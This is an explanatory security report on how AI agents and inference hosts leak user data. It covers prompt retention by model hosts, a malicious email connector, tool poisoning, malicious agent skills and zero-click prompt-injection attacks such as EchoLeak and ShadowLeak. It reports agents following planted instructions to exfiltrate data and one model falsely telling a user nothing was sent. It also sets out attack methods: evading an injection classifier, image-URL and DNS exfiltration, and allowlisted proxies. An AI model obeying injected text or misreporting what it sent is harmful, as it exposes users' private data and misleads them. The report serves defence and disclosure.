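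Moore's report did not name the lab. On 26 November The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Dragos had identified the lab as MiniMax. Two days earlier MiniMax had explained that its security monitoring system extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them to scan for threats. Some of those requests were marked ZDR. MiniMax said it had switched the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and deleted the addresses from those logs. It also said that, apart from the visits to the links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

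The explanation is plausible for many of the visits. Mail filters routinely open links to look for malware, and a scanner would produce regular, automatic traffic. A delay of two or three days is odd, though, because a scanner is most useful before anyone follows the link. MiniMax also did not comment on two other episodes:

- After the link visits stopped on 22 October, someone tried to download private code repositories that prompts to MiniMax's models had mentioned.
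- One secret link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the researchers sent the prompt. Three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the Feishu link and concluded that whoever posted the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But a log of web addresses, like the one MiniMax described, could also have supplied it. Either way, someone had kept at least part of the prompt for more than three weeks.

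Even a harmless scanner can cause trouble by opening private links. Some links, such as one that opens a shared folder, work like passwords. Some sign-in links work only once, so the scanner could use one up before the recipient does. An agent that reads a mailbox will send many such links to its model.

The problem also occurred outside China. One large US provider kept visiting a secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service may well need to visit a page to answer a question, but it should not need to keep visiting it for two months.

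### How the companies responded

On 22 November OpenRouter, the commercial router, removed three providers from its platform and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for individual models. Some of these endpoints lost the status only as a precaution, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all customers who might be affected. It is adapting Moore's method to run regular checks, and is examining network paths to find providers that forward requests to third parties. Endpoints that lost ZDR status must pass validation to regain it.

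OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed. Cornelißen points out that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the removed providers are the same three that had intruders.

Atlas Cloud, a US host that resells MiniMax models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax. It told anyone who had used M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash on its platform to treat every secret sent to those models as exposed, look through their prompts and outputs for keys, passwords and private links, and revoke what they found. These precautions may go further than necessary if MiniMax's account is right, but replacing a key is much safer than waiting to learn whether someone copied it.

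Novita, another host, admitted that a routing error had forwarded some MiniMax requests to MiniMax's official service, where third parties might have read or stored them. Novita did not say when this happened.

One of Together AI's own AI coding agents exposed customers' prompts by putting a credential for a private online repository into public code, according to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*. The company kept samples of customers' requests to three models in the repository, which it used for software testing. It had collected them mostly on four days in June and July. An outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that researchers had planted. The outsider then tested secrets found in the samples, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Together has since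 made zero data retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

### What zero data retention can guarantee

ZDR could prevent a loss like Together's if the host keeps its promise, because an intruder can't download prompts that the host never saved. Suppose a host normally keeps prompts for 30 days and an intruder gets in for one hour. ZDR would reduce what the intruder can take from 30 days of prompts to those that arrive during that hour, or 1/720 as many if traffic is steady.

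The advantage doesn't extend to prompts sent while the intruder is there, so it shrinks the longer the intruder stays. Constantin quotes Moore as saying, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The host must hold the readable prompt in memory while the model processes it, and anyone who controls the server can copy it then.

The host Phala reported that an attacker took over a server running without its full protections. From 21 October to 8 November, the attacker could read requests to one DeepSeek model as the server processed them. NEAR AI (2026) reported that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs its models, and could have seen requests on one server on 8 November. These included requests in the company's confidential mode, so the hardware isolation behind that mode may not have kept them private.

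ZDR also binds only the company that receives the request, so a router may honour it and still pass the prompt to a host that doesn't. OpenRouter's default setting allows providers that may store data, but customers using its programming interface can exclude them and restrict each request to ZDR endpoints. Turning off training in the account settings protects less, because it excludes only providers that train on prompts, and others can still store them.

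Dragos advises customers to choose the hosts themselves and to check that changing a privacy setting changes where requests go. Sending prompts directly to the company that provides the model exposes them to the fewest parties, short of running a model on one's own hardware. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for self-hosting costs $6,950, and Dragos considers self-hosting worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

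### How many canaries are enough

A company can use Moore's method on its own traffic by adding canary tokens to some of the prompts it sends. This can work very quickly for credentials. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by hrbrmstr, describes decoy web servers that offered fake AWS credentials. One visitor took 17 sets, and within ten seconds someone was trying them on Amazon's model service. The credentials belonged to a role that was denied all access to AWS services, so the attempts failed, and hrbrmstr recorded each one. hrbrmstr could not tell whether the six machines behind the main campaign belonged to one person or to several people sharing tools.

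A thief may not try every key, so a company needs enough canaries to make an alert likely. Suppose the thief steals n canaries and tries each one independently with probability p. The chance that the thief tries none of them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one alert is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a thief tries 5% of stolen keys, one canary gives a 5% chance of an alert. With 50 canaries, the chance that the thief misses all of them is 0.95^50, or about 8%, which leaves a 92% chance of an alert.

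| Chance that the thief tries each canary | 10 stolen canaries | 50 stolen canaries | 200 stolen canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The independence assumption can overstate the chance of an alert. Thieves often test keys in bulk with a script, so one decision may cover the whole haul. If 5% of thieves tried every key they stole and the other 95% tried none, fifty canaries would give a 5% chance of an alert, the same as one canary. Real thieves probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and a company can't know where.

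The formula also counts only stolen canaries, and a thief may copy only part of the traffic. If the thief copies a fifth of requests at random and tries 5% of the stolen keys, each planted canary has a 1% chance of raising an alert. Fifty planted canaries then give a 39% chance of at least one alert, compared with 92% if the thief copies every request. Detection also depends on when the canaries are sent. At the host with the largest theft, a company that had sent all its canaries in one September afternoon would probably have missed the thefts in late October. Sending a few every day would have given it a better chance of detecting them.

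A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence of theft than the use of a planted key, because a security scanner, a chat program that previews pages or a search tool may open a link for ordinary reasons. That is why MiniMax could offer an innocent explanation for the visits. A company should treat the use of a planted key as theft, but a visit to a planted link only as a reason to investigate.

### Messages and identity documents

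As in the test of 428 routers, canary keys can't detect someone who only reads messages. If the marketplace sellers had read the prompts without using the passwords, Moore's team would have had no logins to trace.

Fireworks AI, another model host, disclosed a security incident in November that exposed some users' chats with Notion AI, the assistant in a popular note-taking program, according to Ofonagoro (2026) in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*. In October, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) described an open storage folder belonging to the AI service 302.ai that held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. The research outlet Cybernews found the folder, and nobody has confirmed that a criminal found it earlier. A canary in one of those logs would have revealed a theft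 only if the thief had used it.

A company can plant decoy messages, each with a unique link that triggers an alert when opened. The Feishu episode shows that people sometimes open such links, but a thief can read a message, or have a language model summarise it, without doing so. If each stolen decoy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having its link opened, 50 stolen decoys would give about a 5% chance of an alert.

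Fake identity documents would be less likely to reveal a theft. A thief might wait months before using a stolen passport scan to apply for a loan, and a lender that rejected a fake one would have no reason to tell the company that planted it.

McDaniel, whose employer GitGuardian sells software that detects secrets, recommends checking each prompt on the user's own computer and blocking any that contain a credential. This works even if every company that would later handle the prompt is dishonest or has an intruder. It works far better for API keys than for a letter from a clinic, which the agent may need to read in full to do what the user asked.

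## An email connector that copied every message

A company that checks its prompts for secrets still has to give data to its agent's connectors, because a mail connector can't send a message without receiving it. In September 2025, a connector called postmark-mcp began sending its developer hidden copies of the emails agents sent through it. The security company Koi discovered the change and called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server (the Model Context Protocol's term for a connector) found in real use.

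### Two days of clean releases

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their own software. It had written a connector for AI assistants and published the code on GitHub but not on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, so the name postmark-mcp was still free there. On 15 September 2025, a developer with 31 other packages on npm uploaded a copy of Postmark's code under that name, according to The Hacker News (2025). The copy listed as its author a Postmark employee who, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, had created the genuine project.

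Versions up to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that put the developer's address in the blind-copy (BCC) field of outgoing messages. Koi says the tool had become part of developers' daily work, but by the dates in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, the malicious version came out only about two days after the first release. A company that required even a month's track record would have rejected the package.

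When Koi contacted the developer, he didn't reply, but by 25 September he had deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working and sending him mail until their users removed them.

### What the copies contained

In the code that Snyk published, the connector has four functions: sending a message, sending a message from a template, listing the templates and fetching delivery statistics. It could not read a mailbox, and only the first function added the hidden copy.

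Koi lists password resets, invoices, internal memos and confidential documents among the mail at risk. An invoice shows who owes money, how much and when, which is enough for a thief to write a convincing request to pay into a different account. A reply to a customer may include an address, an order history and all the earlier correspondence. The hidden copy also included attachments, which might be contracts, payslips or a scanned passport.

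The connector probably copied few password-reset links. Websites usually send these links from a template and through their own software, without an agent, and either practice would have kept the connector from copying them.

### Confirmed figures and Koi's estimate

The change in version 1.0.16 is well established. Koi and Postmark both describe it, and *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, records the same version. The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads.

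Koi called its estimate of the number of victims and stolen emails a "guestimate". It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day.

The assumption that 20% were in active use is the weakest part of the estimate. Automated systems download packages to copy or scan them, and one developer may download several versions, so 1,500 downloads can represent far fewer than 1,500 users. If only 2% were in active use, the same calculation would give 30 organisations and 300 to 1,500 emails a day. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim or reports how many messages the developer received.

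### Why nobody noticed

To send an email, the agent gave the connector a recipient, a subject and body text. The connector added the hidden recipient and passed the message to Postmark, using the company's own access token. Postmark delivered it to both addresses, as it would for any customer who used the BCC field.

The connector then sent the agent a confirmation that listed only the visible recipient and the subject, and recorded the same two items in its own log. If the agent's software required the user's approval before sending, the user saw the message as the agent had proposed it, without the extra address. The visible recipient couldn't see the address either, because mail systems hide BCC addresses from other recipients.

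The company's network traffic looked normal, because the connector made one encrypted request to Postmark for each email, just as the clean versions had. Postmark's servers then sent out the copies, so they never crossed the victim's network separately. Snyk advised victims to block the developer's domain at the edge of their networks, which was a reasonable precaution but would not have stopped the copies.

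### One connector that misused another

A malicious connector can also steal data it never handles. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this in April, five months before the postmark-mcp case. The researchers connected an agent to a trustworthy WhatsApp connector and a second one they controlled.

Every connector supplies a written description of its tools, and the model reads all the descriptions together to choose which tool to use. The second connector at first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user approved and restarted the connector, it supplied a different description containing instructions for using WhatsApp. The agent followed them and sent the user's chat history to the researchers' number as an ordinary WhatsApp message, without needing to call the fact-of-the-day tool.

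WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption didn't help, because the agent had access at one endpoint, where messages are decrypted. Isolating the second connector from the rest of the computer wouldn't have helped either, because it only supplied text. The agent's software asked for approval before sending, but its window made the message look like a short greeting unless the user inspected it closely. In a further experiment, a planted WhatsApp message made the agent leak the user's contacts without any malicious connector.

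Both attacks relied on a change made after the user had accepted the connector, but a reviewer would have to look for them in different places. The postmark-mcp theft was in the code, so its tool descriptions could stay accurate, while the WhatsApp theft was in a tool description and needed no malicious code. Invariant Labs had named the WhatsApp kind of attack "tool poisoning" in *MCP Security Notification* (2025) and built a scanner, MCP-Scan, to look for it. Snyk recommends the scanner to people worried about postmark-mcp, though it acknowledges that the attack was in the code, not in poisoned text. Agent software could prevent the WhatsApp version by saving the description the user approved and asking for approval again whenever it changes.

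### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

By 2026 thieves were publishing malicious add-ons in large numbers. Users of OpenClaw, an AI agent, extend it with skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Skills are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, and they have broad access to the user's computer. In early February Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. By 16 February it had found 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%.

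Of the first 341 skills, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign. Their documentation looked professional and told the user to install another program before the skill would work. That program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month, and Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills were spreading it. The stealer looks for:

- passwords in the Mac's keychain and data saved in web browsers
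- more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet
- Telegram sessions and chat logs
- SSH keys, which give access to other computers
- files on the desktop and in the documents folder

The campaign mainly targeted cryptocurrency owners, with 111 skills that posed as wallet tools or trackers. Another 17 claimed to connect the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. One skill outside the campaign posed as a weather tool and, without needing an extra program, sent its author the file in which the agent kept its own credentials.

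ClawHub responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, and with another scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. Two of them delivered password stealers to Macs through the false installation requirement that Koi had documented in over 300 skills. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

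Some thieves also followed the postmark-mcp pattern of publishing a harmless version first and adding the theft later. In August TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that Zenity Labs had found cloned skills whose publishers later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

### How well scanners detect malicious tools

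*MalTool*, published in February 2026, tested how well scanners detect malicious code in agents' tools. It defines 13 malicious behaviours in three classes. Five violate confidentiality, for example by sending the user's data to an attacker or searching for credentials. Four damage integrity, for example by deleting files or planting false records in the agent's memory. The other four reduce availability, for example by encrypting files or occupying the processor.

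The researchers had language models write 100 malicious tools for each behaviour. They ran every tool in a controlled environment to confirm that it did the intended harm and rejected any that were too similar to earlier ones, which left them with 1,300. They also inserted the malicious code into 5,727 real tools from public catalogues, and kept another 4,846 real tools unchanged to measure false alarms. Safety training didn't prevent commercial models from writing malicious tools, and each working tool cost between one and four cents on average.

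The table gives results for two kinds of theft inserted into real tools. The last column covers 70 unchanged code repositories for communication tools, the category closest to an email connector.

| Scanner | Missed tools that send the user's data to an attacker | Missed tools that search for credentials | False alarms on communication tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 16.8% | 5.2% | 61.4% |
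| Semgrep | 62.6% | 60.8% | 15.7% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 46.9% | 66.9% | 47.1% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 13.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 66.0% | 71.0% | 25.7% |
| All six together | 9.3% | 4.3% | 65.7% |

VirusTotal's result helps explain why malicious skills stayed on ClawHub. Antivirus programs are good at recognising malware that someone has already reported, but these tools were new. Running all six scanners catches most of the thefts, but it also flags about two-thirds of harmless repositories, so someone would have to check nearly everything by hand. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged tools and found no malicious behaviour in any.

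*MalTool* concludes that existing scanners are unreliable, which is fair across all 13 behaviours. But Cisco's scanner did rather well on the kind of theft closest to postmark-mcp, catching 86% of the tools that sent data to an attacker and flagging only about 7 of the 1,147 harmless repositories. It might still have missed postmark-mcp, because the test tools contacted the attacker's server directly, while postmark-mcp contacted only Postmark. The test also covered only Python tools, and postmark-mcp was written in JavaScript.

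The researchers suggest that scanners compare a tool's code with its description. This check would suit the postmark-mcp case, since no honest description of a mail tool would justify copying every message to the same third party.

### Which controls would have worked

| Control | Would it have stopped the copying? | Would it have revealed the copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Only if pinned to 1.0.15 or earlier | No |
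| Review of updates | Yes, if the reviewer read the changed code | Yes, before installation |
| Official sources only | Yes | Not needed |
| Permission to send mail but not read it | No | No |
| Limits on recipients, enforced outside the connector | Yes | Yes, through rejected messages |
| Recipient logs at the mail service | No | Yes, after the first copy |
| Data loss prevention | Probably not | Probably not |

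Pinning a package means fixing its exact version so that the computer doesn't install a newer one automatically. This would have protected a company that installed postmark-mcp in its first two days, but a company that first installed it on 18 September would have pinned the malicious version. Pinning also keeps old security flaws in place, so it only works well if someone regularly reviews the updates.

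A programmer could have compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 in a few minutes, and an unfamiliar address in a BCC field is hard to explain innocently. A reviewer who checked only which servers the connector contacted would have found nothing wrong. Agent software doesn't always give users a chance to review a change. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that Claude Code loaded new automatic commands from an updated plugin without asking the user again.

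Waiting to install a new release takes less work than reviewing it. The package was on npm for about ten days in total, so a rule against installing any release less than two weeks old would have kept it out. The rule depends on somebody else finding the problem during the wait, as Koi did.

**Official sources.** Postmark had never published its connector on npm, and it advises customers to use only the tools listed in its documentation. Customers who followed this advice would have avoided the fake. A listing in a public catalogue is much weaker evidence that a connector can be trusted. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed connectors, some of which relied on expired domains that a stranger might be able to register. Impersonation has continued. In June 2026 a package on npm took a name very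 close to that of the official GitHub connector, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026). In December The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) described fake cryptocurrency connectors that started stealing before the agent had used any of their tools.

Red Canary's *Threats to AI infrastructure* recommends that companies keep their own registry of connectors they have checked, and audit each one's code before use. The registry would offer employees only the approved version and hold back 1.0.16 until someone had checked it.

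Restricting the connector's access token to sending mail would not have stopped the theft, since a connector that can send a message can also add a BCC address to it. The restriction would still be worthwhile, because a malicious connector that can also read the mailbox could take years of old messages as well as new ones.

A limit on recipients would have worked better. An agent that sends weekly reports to twenty colleagues needs only their addresses, so the mail service could reject messages to anyone else. A sales agent that writes to new customers can't use such a list, but the company could still reject any of its messages that have a BCC recipient. Either rule has to run at the mail service or in a separate program in front of it, since a malicious connector could skip a rule in its own code.

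Koi and Postmark both told users to check their email logs, and Koi specifically recommended searching for copies sent to the developer's domain. Users need the mail service's log because the connector's own log left out the hidden recipient. A company could also compare the two logs automatically. If the agent asked for 100 emails to one person each and the mail service recorded 200 recipients, something added the other 100. The comparison could raise an alarm after the first email, but the company can't get that email back.

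**Data loss prevention.** Many companies run data loss prevention (DLP) software on their own mail servers, but these messages never passed through those servers. Koi says that connectors bypass both DLP and mail gateways. DLP software on the employee's computer might have been able to read the request to Postmark, but it would have found a message the company wanted to send, with one extra recipient. A rule that blocked the message because of its text would also have blocked the customer's copy.

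Some DLP products match patterns such as card numbers and also recognise passages from documents that the company has registered as confidential. Neither method would catch a newly written sentence such as "We can go down to 4.2 million, but let them make the next offer," because it has no special format and matches no stored document. A rule against mentioning sums of money would block every invoice. A language model could recognise that the sentence concerns a negotiation, but it would also need to know who will receive it, since the sentence is harmless in an email to the company's lawyer but would reveal the company's lowest price if sent to the buyer.

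## A single email that turned an office assistant against its user

Unlike the postmark-mcp theft, which required people to install a connector, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot required only an email, which the recipient didn't have to open. The security company Aim Security disclosed the attack in June 2025, and its research team, Aim Labs, named the flaw EchoLeak. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time of the disclosure, and nobody has reported a victim.

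Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An outsider who can't ask Copilot questions could still add text to the material it searches by emailing an employee.

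### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Microsoft checked incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the researchers got past it by wording the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient. Microsoft had assumed that instructions for a machine look different from instructions for a person. Office emails often contain requests to collect documents and pass on figures, so wording alone is a weak sign of an attack.

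The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about something unrelated, such as the leave policy. Search systems of this kind usually turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the passages closest to the question. A short email on one subject would rarely come up, so the researchers sent a long one with sections on many ordinary office subjects, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. The attack showed that a relevant passage isn't necessarily safe to put in the prompt, since a stranger can write one as easily as a colleague can.

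The email contained an instruction for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its prompt. That could include the earlier conversation and any messages or files that Copilot had retrieved for the question. The employee was allowed to see these documents, so Copilot's access controls didn't help. They didn't check whether the employee wanted what Copilot then did with the documents. Aim Labs calls this failure, in which text from outside an organisation directs the model to data inside it, an "LLM scope violation".

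The model also did the thief's sorting, and unlike pattern matching it could recognise a sensitive message by its meaning.

Copilot couldn't send email itself, so an attacker needed another way to get the data out. As in the attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, the planted instructions had the model put the stolen text into the web address of an image in its answer.

Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The page also had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on that list, but a Microsoft Teams service was. Microsoft had assumed that a request to one of its own domains would stay there, but this service would fetch any web address it received. The browser requested the image through Teams, which passed the request,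 with the data in it, to the attacker's server.

### What the user saw

Security researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't need to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The attack still depends on the victim using Copilot, because the planted text has no effect until Copilot retrieves it to answer a question. The browser then sends out the stolen data automatically when it displays the answer.

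According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the user saw an ordinary reply, perhaps with what looked like a broken image. Copilot normally lists the sources of an answer, but the email also told it not to cite that email, so a user who wondered about the image would have had nothing to connect it with a message from a stranger.

One answer could leak only what was in that conversation, not the whole mailbox. But the email stayed in the mailbox, so the assistant could presumably retrieve it again when answering later questions and leak something else.

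### The fix and the successor

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. The final fix ran on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim knew of no setting that customers could have changed earlier to stop the attack.

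Microsoft said no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none. This is probably right, but the statement Goldman quotes doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. Customers would have struggled to check for themselves, because their network logs would show only a browser contacting Teams, which is routine at any company that uses Teams.

On 3 December 2026, the same researchers, now at the network security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Again, an unread email took effect when the user asked Copilot something. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft had patched all three by 15 November,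 and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that the image attack sent its data out through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams, but attackers could use Bing in much the same way. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made."

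A safeguard can also act too late. In another attack, which needed one click on a prepared link, Microsoft's safeguard turned dangerous output into harmless text only after Copilot's answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as the model writes them, so the browser had already requested the image by then, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*.

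### Requests from the provider's own servers

Unlike EchoLeak, ShadowLeak did not use the victim's browser, where an employer has some control. The attack, which the security company Radware found in 2025, worked against Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading websites and, if the user connects them, mailboxes and files. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which a user asked for research on the day's emails. One email contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them by opening a web address that contained an employee's name and home address.

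The agent's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so the request never crossed the employer's network and inspecting the company's traffic would not have revealed it. The attack also left no broken image for the user to notice. Radware saw no limit on which addresses the agent could open, whereas an image in a chat window usually has to come from an approved domain. The agent refused the first attempts, but the final version of the email succeeded every time in repeated tests. The same approach should work through any connector that brings in text from other people, including shared files, calendar invitations and chat messages.

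### Link previews in chat apps

Many people now talk to their agents through Slack or Telegram. When somebody posts a link there, the app fetches the page to show a preview with its title and a small picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* showed in 2026 that these previews can leak data the same way EchoLeak's image did. A planted instruction makes the agent post a link with private data in the address, and the app requests the page as soon as the message appears.

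Neither product has a bug in the usual sense. Link previews are meant for links that people post, and the agent only writes a message. PromptArmor, which sells AI security monitoring, found that OpenClaw was exposed on Telegram with its default settings. The data stopped arriving once the researchers turned off Telegram previews in OpenClaw's settings.

### A hidden path out of ChatGPT's code environment

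ChatGPT can run Python code in a sandbox that OpenAI designed to have no internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that ordinary connections failed, but the sandbox could still look up domain names, which was enough to carry data out.

To reach a website, a computer first looks up the numerical address for the site's name. The lookup passes through intermediate servers to one controlled by the domain's owner, who can therefore see every name looked up under that domain. If an attacker owns the domain, code in the sandbox can send them stolen text by writing it into those names, without ever opening a connection to the attacker. A full domain name has at most 253 characters, so a page of 3,000 characters needs at least twelve lookups.

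The attack started when the user pasted a prompt into the chat, perhaps from a website that advertised it as a productivity trick. An attacker could also build the instructions into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT configured for others to use. Check Point built one that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the researchers' server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

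That answer should carry no weight in any investigation, because a model has no record of what its sandbox sends over the network and can only repeat how the system is supposed to work.

### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that carries out longer tasks with the user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for approval before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, public by May 2026, reported that Cowork did not ask before sending messages to the user's own account. This exception presumably exists because writing to oneself seems harmless.

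But such a message could contain images from outside servers. In PromptArmor's test, the user had uploaded a skill from the internet, and five of its 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a summary of the week's work, the agent collected download links for recent files and put them into the addresses of images in a Teams message. Anyone with a link could download the file without a password. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images and so sent the links to the attacker.

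The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked on Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger of the two models Cowork offered. That model searched more thoroughly for recent files and so leaked more of them. A user might well schedule a weekly summary to run automatically, with nobody watching.

PromptArmor reported a separate flaw to Microsoft on 24 June 2026. Cowork ran code in a sandbox that blocked external connections, but a service outside the sandbox copied files in and out and accepted any web address. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how a malicious script in a skill could use this service to fetch an attacker's commands and return the results, including emails, files and chat history. Programs already running in the background continued even after the user pressed the stop button.

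| Disclosure | What sent the data out | What the user had to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The browser, through a Teams service | Ask Copilot a question | Fixed May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | OpenAI's servers | Ask for research on the mailbox | Fixed early August 2025 |
| Link previews | The chat app | Receive the agent's message | No general fix; users can turn previews off where the software allows it |
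| ChatGPT code environment | Domain-name lookups | Paste a prompt or use a malicious custom GPT | Fixed 20 February 2026 |
| Cowork messages | Teams or Outlook | Run a malicious skill and open the message | No fix in PromptArmor's account |
| Cowork file copying | A Microsoft service outside the sandbox | Run a malicious skill | Fixed by 19 August 2026 |
| ReLeak | An image through Bing, a file link, or code | Ask Copilot a question | Fixed September to November 2026 |

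All of these come from researchers' demonstrations. PromptArmor published the Cowork message problem as a design risk rather than a bug to fix. Administrators can make the stolen links useless by blocking file downloads for sensitive sites. But employees then can't download or print those files, or open them in Microsoft's desktop programs.

### When the service itself asks for data

In December 2026 the instructions came from a large company's own systems. A developer had an agent query his Alibaba Cloud account through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour some requests began to return a block of English text addressed to the agent, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The text asked for:

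- the computer's login name and the email address in the developer's Git settings
- the public internet address and cloud region
- the agent's name and model, and the address of the code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and permitted tools

None of this was needed to answer the queries. KIberblick's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the text's threat to reject the request and its promise that an agent could continue if it complied.

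Alibaba Cloud replied on 2 December that this was a security measure against suspected automated abuse. It said the user's frequent calls had triggered a rule, and it would use the details only for security. It also said that in future it would act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use and no longer deliver such measures as prompts.

The reply confirms that the text came from Alibaba, which was already likely because the developer had found a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain on the connection. The trigger is still unclear. The developer also got the text after a single request, as long as the request carried the official tool's exact identifier. His earlier hour of heavy use may have marked his account, but another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour at all. The developer sent nothing back, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether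 it received any data.

A service has a legitimate reason to distinguish abusive programs from customers, but it can refuse a request or ask the customer to prove their identity. Asking the agent instead bypasses the person whose consent the service needs, and the agent's instructions may contain information that a company would never share with a supplier.

### How far egress control helps

An agent that can follow instructions in a stranger's text and access private data has two parts of the lethal trifecta. Egress control tries to remove the third, which is the ability to send data out. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model, because a firewall that blocks a server will do so no matter how persuasive the email was.

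But the rule has to run where the request leaves. An employer's firewall could have detected only a request to Teams in EchoLeak and nothing in ShadowLeak. Customers of a hosted agent therefore depend on the provider's rules, but they can withhold a capability themselves, for instance by not letting the same agent session both read the mailbox and browse the web.

An assistant's answers rarely need pictures from unknown servers, so blocking remote images there does little harm. Reddy and Gujral expect a strict image policy to stop EchoLeak's automatic leak, though they base this on analysis, not experiments. The policy would have to block services that fetch other addresses on request, as the Teams service did. Blocking remote images is harder in an inbox, where people expect newsletters to have pictures. A mail or chat program could still refuse remote images in messages that an agent wrote,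 which would have stopped the Cowork leak.

Turning off link previews is even less disruptive, since the user loses only a title and a thumbnail. The link stays in the message, but the attacker needs the user to click it. That is a real improvement, though some users will still click it.

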